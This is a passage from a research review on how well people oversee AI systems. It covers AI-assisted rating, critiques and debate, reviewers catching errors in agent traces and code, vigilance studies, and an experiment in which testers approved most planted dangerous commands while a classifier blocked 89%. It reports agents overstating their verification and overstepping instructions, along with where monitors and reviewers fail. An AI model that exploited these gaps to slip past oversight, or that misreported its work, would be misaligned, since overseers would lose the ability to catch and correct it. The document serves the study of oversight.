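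| Unsafe robot plans recognized | 89.7% to 81.2% | 89.7% to 84.9% |

Assistance made little difference to overall accuracy, but raters who had it corrected far fewer of the AI's errors and missed more unsafe plans. This happened even though the suggestions appeared in random order without confidence scores. On two of the datasets, when the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters picked the right one only 11% and 16% of the time, which is worse than choosing a suggestion at random.

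These comparisons are not a clean experiment, because Shi, Christ and colleagues recruited the groups in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. They also let the AI search the web when measuring its accuracy on two factual datasets, but not when it was assisting raters. On one of these datasets, the three suggestions reduced raters' accuracy by 26.3 points. It supplied only 300 of the questions, but without it, overall accuracy with suggestions would have risen by about a point instead of falling.

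The researchers also describe two mistakes that nearly gave them the wrong result. In data collected before they built their rating platform, some unassisted questions had about seven votes, while assisted ones had three, and more votes make a group more accurate. On another dataset, their software rejected a quarter of unassisted answers because of formatting, but almost none from the subtask group, whose screen controlled the format. They corrected both problems, which would be easy to miss in a comparison of interfaces.

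### From AI critiques to AI debates

An AI can also point out possible flaws and leave the verdict to the rater. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on summaries in 2022. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), evaluators who saw the AI's critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did unassisted.

OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It caught more deliberately inserted bugs than human contractors. Contractors who used it wrote more complete critiques than those working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. A critic that lists more problems usually lists more false ones too, and people helped mainly by removing those. But Jain and colleagues note that people using CriticGPT didn't outperform CriticGPT alone.

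By late 2025, OpenAI had turned the idea into an everyday tool, an automated code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* and argue that AI systems now produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz said that the reviewer examines every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that 80% of reactions to it are positive. These reactions show that engineers like its comments, but not which bugs both the AI and the engineers missed. Trębacz also named over-reliance by developers as a risk.

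A shared critique can make raters agree for the wrong reason. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who read the same AI critique of a research paper gave it scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to prove that the critique caused the closer agreement.

If a critique is hard to check, another AI can criticize it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested whether people find each further step easier. On math questions from China's college entrance exam, a small AI model answered 46% correctly. People were right 53% of the time when they judged its answers, and 56% when they judged critiques of those answers. On an English test, people took 22.4 minutes per task to answer the questions themselves and 15.5 to judge critiques of an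 AI's answers. The accuracy gains are small, but this is one of the few results in which AI help reduced both time and errors.

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, so the rater sees the case against each answer. Debate didn't help in the DeepMind study, where raters were right 64.9% of the time with it and 67.3% without it. The AI hadn't been trained to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much to read as with any other kind of assistance.

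*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to hold a false belief about the topic. Another group questioned a single AI that had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. That group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, about what they would get by always agreeing with the AI.

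The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is weaker than these changes suggest. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92 after a debate and 39 out of 80 after talking to one AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The debate group also had more room to improve. Each debate could run to 600 words, which can add nearly two and a half minutes of reading to each choice between two statements.

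## How well do people catch errors in an AI agent's work?

An AI agent leaves a record much longer than a 600-word debate. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute research run in which an agent retrieved 207 papers and produced 24 hypotheses, 40 experiments and 29 findings. The researcher who requested the work had 20 minutes to review it.

Even in a short trace, a reader can miss a step the agent should have taken but didn't, because the trace lists only what the agent did. Suppose the agent in the train example never checked for engineering works on the line. Every step in its trace could be correct, and the traveler could still miss the meeting.

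The final answer can also be right when part of the record is false. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a run in which the agent found the correct title of an essay but overstated how thoroughly it had verified the evidence. A reviewer who checked only the title would have missed the overstatement.

Finding the faulty steps is hard even for people who read the whole record. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked errors in 50 failed runs totaling 1,373 steps. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.54, even though they had to give evidence for every mark. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. A human reviewer could have used this evidence but would have needed to find it first.

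Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result afterwards. Most experiments on catching errors concern reviewing the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* summarizes such interviews and reports that developers tend to spot-check an agent's work rather than review it in full.

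### Three studies of a web-using agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the standard trace. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

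| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the aquarium task, some small errors went unnoticed or uncorrected. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also didn't tick the box that showed resident prices, so it assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed this assumption. The researchers accepted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so they would have counted more errors under a stricter rule.

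Some participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. Several added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and one accepted a list with five of the six relevant recipes as "probably good enough". The researchers had to adjust their reference labels to match, which a fixed question with one right answer would not have required.

The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and listed the agent's assumptions. The full trace was also always available.

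| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People were most accurate with the specification display, but they took more than two minutes longer per task. Each display had its own three tasks, so easier tasks could explain its lead. When the answer was wrong, people gave 15 correct verdicts out of 23 with the best display and nine out of 23 with the worst.

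When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's approach looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent visited a sensible page, but not that it misread the page. Participants ranked the full trace best for checking an answer but liked using it least.

### Faster, more confident, no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited 12 new participants and added the specification to the standard trace. Participants could click a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Icons showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it, or left it unresolved. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

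The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = (1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)) × (M₁ − M₂)/s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and old interfaces, s is the pooled standard deviation, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations. The first factor corrects for the fact that differences tend to be overestimated in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For comparisons across all answers, the researchers used a version for paired data.

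When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 271 seconds with the standard trace and 230 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, which gives a corrected standardized difference (g) of −0.65. If the times follow a normal curve, the average time with the new interface was shorter than about 74% of the times with the standard trace.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
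|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when an error was missed, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The −0.65 covers only the errors that people found. Across all answers, the new interface saved 12 seconds, or 5%, and the confidence intervals for both time differences include zero. So the interface may have helped people find errors faster, but the evidence is weak.

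The change in accuracy is even less encouraging than its small effect size (g = 0.18). Based on the paper's percentages and average confidence scores, people appear to have caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain, from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48, came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the standard trace. With only 24 wrong answers, the true catch rates could still differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction.

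Confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy. With the standard trace, average confidence was 5.05 when people accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. A second review of every low-confidence approval would have found some of the missed errors with the standard trace, but probably not with the new interface.

The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick if the trace wrongly showed it as met. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the tasks themselves. This may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces, because people who look up the answer themselves depend less on the trace.

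### Errors that change the shape of the record

A diagram can help people find errors that are visible in its structure. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed office tasks. In some sessions, they saw a chat window with the agent's progress and final output. In others, they could also open a graph of the completed steps and inspect each step's inputs and outputs.

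| Error | Correct verdicts with chat | Correct verdicts with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent didn't filter out old customer reviews | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
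| All sessions | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

Every run contained an error, so greater suspicion could have raised the scores, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues. But suspicion alone doesn't explain why the graph helped so much with the swapped articles and so little with the fictional place. A swapped destination or a missing branch changes the graph, while the wrong place name is a detail inside one box. Among participants who found the errors in the article and book tasks, 70% said the graph had helped them notice.

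This may also explain why the flowchart did so badly in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, because a flowchart looks the same whether the agent found a ticket price or invented it.

Accuracy also varied with how people used the graph. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that people who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose their own strategies, so careful people may have been more likely both to compare sources and to find errors. The study doesn't report how long the reviews took or how much effort they required.

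Another diagram made people both faster and more accurate, though on an easier test. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's steps as a tree and marks failures in red. Twenty participants answered multiple-choice questions about excerpts from coding sessions. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the ordinary log, and their average times were 44.0 and 99.7 seconds, respectively.

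Those questions covered what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong, and why. People answering a multiple-choice question know what to look for and have the right answer among their options, whereas a reviewer has to decide what to look for and may not know that there is an error to find.

### Faults that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied reviewers in that harder position. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to complete six small programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had an obvious fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in the last two it had a silent fault that the tests didn't detect. Participants had to pass the tests before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

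Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight, and the same work looked very different depending on which sense was used. The results cover 71 tasks with silent faults.

| Sense of oversight | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | 34 of 43 failures received a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Behavioral | What people visibly did to check | People went beyond the required tests in 65 of 71 tasks |
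| Effective | Whether checking led people to find and fix the fault | People resolved the fault in 28 of 71 tasks |

People were therefore highly confident in 79% of their failures. They fixed only 39% of the silent faults. They caught slightly more than that, because in four other tasks they recognized the fault but didn't fix it.

Most failures happened because people didn't run the right check. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

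People's checks for problems specific to the task produced evidence that could expose the fault in 35 of the 71 tasks. They recognized the fault in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more faults in other ways. In 34 of the 43 failures, people never produced the evidence they needed, and they misread it in only five. A clearer display of test results might have helped in those five, but in most of the failures people needed help deciding what to test.

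More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Less experienced people were not less confident to the same degree. Frequent use of AI agents was not clearly associated with success.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between rounds, participants saw how their earlier code had performed on a broader set of tests. They were no more likely to do extra checks afterwards, but their extra checks more often led them to recognize the fault. Practice may explain some of the improvement, as may learning that the tasks contained hidden faults. Users of real agents rarely get such prompt feedback on errors they missed.

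An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the second figure comes from six people.

### Does spending longer find more faults?

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not. These times cover the whole task, including any time spent working out the fault's cause, correcting the code and testing it again. If that work took five minutes, people would have spent the same time looking for the fault in both cases, so the difference doesn't show that reviewers would catch more faults if they slowed down.

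Other evidence from the study doesn't settle the order of events. People weren't typing for 62% of the time on resolved tasks and 43% on unresolved ones. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they were reading or thinking during these pauses, but some of the pauses could also have come after they found the fault, while they waited for the agent to rewrite the code.

Longer tasks didn't have higher success rates either.

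| Task | Silent faults resolved | Mean time | Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up charges and refunds | 75% | 6.1 minutes | 4.50 |
| Merge duplicate tags | 50% | 10.1 minutes | 3.83 |
| Order a waiting list | 45% | 6.4 minutes | 4.27 |
| Find each machine's latest status | 33% | 7.9 minutes | 4.00 |
| List who attended each class | 25% | 7.3 minutes | 4.08 |
| Merge overlapping class times | 8% | 8.7 minutes | 4.08 |

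People resolved the most faults in the task that took the least time. They spent two and a half minutes longer on the overlapping-times task, but only one person in 12 succeeded. The agent's code merged classes that ran back to back, and a person could spend a long time testing other examples without trying a class that ended exactly when another began.

In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the timer stopped when people gave their verdict and they didn't have to fix anything, so their times didn't include repair. With the standard trace, they took 271 seconds when they found an error and 252 when they missed one. With the new interface, they took 230 and 234 seconds. The soft limit of five minutes may have kept the times close together, but these figures suggest that much of the five-minute gap in the programming study came from repair.

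People still need some time, since they can't find a fault in code they haven't read or tested. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly giving people different amounts of time and recording when they first notice a fault. Until then, a short review is a reason to suspect that a person didn't check properly, but people can also spend a long time on a review and still check poorly.

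People rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they resolved the silent fault and 3.49 when they didn't, so these ratings were more informative than confidence ratings. But they have a similar problem. People gave them after finishing the task, so those who had just found a fault may have felt thorough because of it.

### Lower workload with Atlas

Suh and colleagues measured workload. They asked 14 researchers for two research questions each and had an agent investigate each question, which took 84 minutes on average. Each researcher reviewed the agent's work on one question in an ordinary workspace, with a chat window and a document viewer, and its work on the other in Atlas.

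Atlas shows the run as a tree with the research question at its root. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or rejected, with its recorded reasons. Users can also arrange the agent's papers and findings as a list, table, timeline, graph, set of clusters or chart. The ordinary workspace contained the same kinds of information about rejected and postponed directions, but users had to find it in a long chat record.

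The median score on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire fell from 12.0 with the ordinary workspace to 8.8 with Atlas, on a scale from 0 to 20. This equals a drop from 60 to 44 on the more familiar scale from 0 to 100. Thirteen of the 14 participants reported a lower workload, mainly because of lower mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People felt less hurried with Atlas even though both reviews had the same time limit.

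Participants also felt that they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas, rating this 6.0, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. These ratings measure perceived oversight, and the study had no planted errors or reference verdicts. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish whether Atlas makes people's checks more accurate. Each participant reviewed a different research question in each workspace, so some of the difference in workload could have come from the runs themselves, though a chance difference is unlikely to favor Atlas for 13 of the 14 participants.

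In a less formal trial, six participants used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. The tree made that error easier to find, but one case can't show how many other errors people missed.

### Has lower workload meant better detection?

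None of these interface comparisons reports both workload questionnaire results and a catch rate. The Atlas study measured workload without accuracy, while the studies of workflow graphs and of VibeTrace measured accuracy without workload. Participants in the programming study filled in the NASA-TLX after every task, but the paper doesn't report whether their workload was related to finding faults.

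Time is the nearest substitute, and the results on it differ. VibeTrace saved time and improved answers to set questions. The redesigned trace in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study saved little or no time, and people caught the same number of errors. The task in the second study is much closer to a real review, so its result should carry more weight, even though the sample was small.

A tree that saves people from searching through a chat record could reduce their workload and leave them more attention for checking the agent's decisions. But workload would also fall if people checked less, which the green ticks may have encouraged.

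A fair test would plant errors in some long agent runs, including both wrong facts and missing steps, and mix these runs with sound ones so that reviewers couldn't succeed by rejecting everything. Reviewers would use both interfaces under the same time limit, and the researchers would report catch rates, false alarms and workload together. Detecting a modest improvement would require far more than 24 judgments of flawed work per interface.

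Developers can also try to reduce the number of errors that reviewers have to catch. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of dividing control between a person and an agent working on live websites, with 48 participants. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the strategy had more effect on how often people were exposed to problematic actions than on how well they corrected them. If this holds for other agents, deciding when an agent must stop and ask may matter more than redesigning the trace that people read afterwards.

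## What happens when people must approve many actions in a row?

An agent that asks for permission more often gives people more chances to stop a dangerous action, but also more requests to read, nearly all of them safe. Decades before coding agents existed, psychologists were studying how people cope with watching for rare targets over long periods.

### Attention during a long watch

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed. People watched a pointer move around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step per second. They had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 steps.

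Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. After the first half hour, people missed many more skips, and they didn't improve as the session went on. Those who took the break recovered fully. In one two-hour version, a telephone message after the first hour urged people to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the call as an interruption. Elsewhere in Mackworth's experiments, urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

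A later study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 52 people watch a simulated radar display for two hours. They took longer to notice changes as the session went on.

Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals (a lower d′), or they may want more evidence before they report one. They may also look away or daydream, which reduces both hits and false alarms. In the 1960s, Broadbent and Gregory found no fall in d′, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found one. *Beyond detection rate* points out that the detection rate alone can't separate these explanations. An approver who reads every command but hesitates to object needs encouragement to object sooner, but that won't help an approver who has stopped reading.

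Observers in Mackworth's task could miss a skip by looking away for a second, whereas a prompt to approve an agent's action stays on the screen until somebody answers it. People see the prompt but may not notice what is wrong with it, so research on rare targets is the closer comparison.

### Looking for something rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed people images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers attributed the difference to people ending their searches sooner after repeatedly answering "nothing here" correctly.

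Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), tested whether people fail to see rare targets or simply answer too fast. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 screens of everyday objects, pressing one key if they found a tool and another if they didn't. Ten of them could also press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Screens with a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed, with correction key |
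|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The second group missed 27% of the rarest tools before making corrections, close to the first group's 31%. Many of the misses were therefore slips, which people noticed just after pressing the wrong key. If an agent runs a command as soon as a person approves it, the person can't correct a slip. A delay of a few seconds with a cancel button might catch some slips, but it wouldn't help with commands that people never read.

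Slips can't fully explain why people miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, even though they had to wait before answering. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses to wandering attention.

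Rarity can affect experts too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Fleck and Mitroff, however, cite an earlier radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity. They note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their own participants took less than three seconds per screen. People approving an agent's commands probably work at a pace closer to that of Fleck and Mitroff's participants.

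The effect also depends on whether people get feedback on their decisions. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, discuss an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people became more likely to call a doubtful item a target when targets were rare. So we can't predict from rarity alone how often people will approve a dangerous command.

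### The Claude Code experiment

The largest direct test comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks the user before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click without reading.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are inattentive. If one request in 100 were unsafe, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only the unsafe ones would approve 99%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

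Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew only that they were in a coding study and that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

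The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate the remaining cells of this table by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
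| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a tester review the commands that the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more, raising the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, possibly because the missed commands had fewer obvious signs of harm.

Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like Mackworth's decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Testers who rush may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, and they may have been careless from the start.

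Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, when they were presumably fresh.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and it benefits when customers let the agent run for longer. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so we can't calculate d′ or tell whether the testers failed to recognize danger or were reluctant to object. Developers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, but the testers knew somebody was judging their work, which should have made them more careful than usual. These objections probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% may not hold for developers at work.

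Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. The company had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users bypass the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Requiring approval for every action can therefore lead users to turn off approval requests altogether.

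### A model of a reviewer with limited capacity

If each request uses up some attention, asking about more actions could make people catch fewer dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out for a simulated reviewer. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 actions. The catch rate then falls to 60% by the 45th action and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

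Turan applied this to 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. By Turan's own labels, 83 needed a person's approval or should never have run. Fixed rules scored the risk of clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. Actions at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

| Capacity | Best share to review | Dangers that got through at that share | Dangers that got through when everything was reviewed |
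|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, reviewing more actions does harm only when the extra ones are mostly safe. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 sees 50 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the queue. The average catch rate is 87%, so the reviewer stops 8.7 of the dangerous actions. If 50 more actions are added and only one is dangerous, the average catch rate falls to about 56%, and the reviewer stops 6.1 of the 11. If ten of the added actions were dangerous instead, the reviewer would stop 11.1 of the 20, more than before. Under this model, it is therefore better to leave out the safest requests than to cut requests at random.

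Turan acknowledges that this is a simulation, not a study of people. The result follows from an assumed decline in the reviewer's performance, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers, while Mackworth's observers recovered after a break. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangers early in a session, less than the simulated reviewer catches at its worst. The model shows how a stricter policy could backfire, but its best shares are not a guide to how often a real agent should ask for approval.

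A simpler calculation, without a fatigue curve, supports the same conclusion. The share of dangerous actions that people stop is the share that prompts cover multiplied by the share of those that people catch. Suppose one policy prompts people about 80% of dangerous actions, and people who see few prompts catch 17% of those. Another policy prompts them about every dangerous action, but people who see many prompts catch 5%. People would stop about 14% of dangerous actions under the first policy and 5% under the second.

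0.80 × 0.17 = 13.6%

1.00 × 0.05 = 5%

The first, narrower policy stops more dangers even though a fifth of them never reach a person. (The 13.6% it stops matches the testers' overall catch rate only by coincidence.) With these catch rates, it would stop more than the other policy as long as it covered more than about 29% of dangers. But at 80% coverage it would still let through 86% of them, so a developer who only cuts the number of prompts has not solved much.

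### Asking less often

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode cuts approval prompts by sorting actions into tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later. A classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and web requests. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

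In that earlier evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, which the company counts as false alarms. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

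Filtering could also help by making dangerous requests a larger share of those the person reviews. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a filter automatically approves 900 safe ones, ten of the remaining 100 are dangerous. In Fleck and Mitroff's task, people without a correction key missed 19% of targets when targets appeared on 10% of screens, and 31% when they appeared on 2%. The benefit disappears if the filter also blocks most of the dangerous requests, because those left for the person to catch will again be rare.

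None of this evidence shows that people who see fewer prompts read each one more carefully. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to see 5, 20 or 80 safe prompts before a dangerous one, and also record how many safe prompts they reject.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

Anthropic's experiment used a planted command to measure attention, but planted items may also improve it. At airports in many countries, software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies screeners who spot it that it was a test. Becker and colleagues describe how screeners whose monthly scores drop too low must attend extra training.

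In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. In one block, they did 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which contained a T. Another block added 50 searches with feedback. For some students, these extra searches were scattered through the block and all contained a T, which raised the share of searches with a T from 10% to 25%. The others got them in one burst, and half contained a T. With the extra searches, both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Of seven remedies tested in an earlier project, only a version of the burst method improved detection, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that it also increased false alarms.

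The benefit doesn't transfer well to targets of a different kind. When students looked for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that the planted items drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the screen. If this holds for commands, a developer who plants only file deletions would train people to notice file deletions, but they might still miss an upload of private data. The planted commands would need to be as varied and subtle as the real dangers.

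Fifty feedback screens at three seconds each added two and a half minutes to a fairly short task. A second reviewer is the obvious alternative to inserting test cases, but this requires more labor, and studies have found mixed results on whether it reduces the effect of rarity. In one experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

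In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and treating a miss as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. Their position paper doesn't test the idea. A single miss would be a poor signal, since most of Anthropic's testers missed theirs early on.

### Breaks, rotation and plans

Breaks have the longest record of success. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes, which take up about a tenth of the working time, greatly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of reactions. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks and sharing long jobs among several reviewers, but there is no comparable experiment on people who approve an agent's actions. Unlike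 a radar watch, a developer's day is already interrupted by approval prompts, so a further interruption may not be refreshing.

Asking people to review a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they engage more with plans. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design or have thought of something to add. Anthropic does not report how often users catch dangerous steps hidden in plans.

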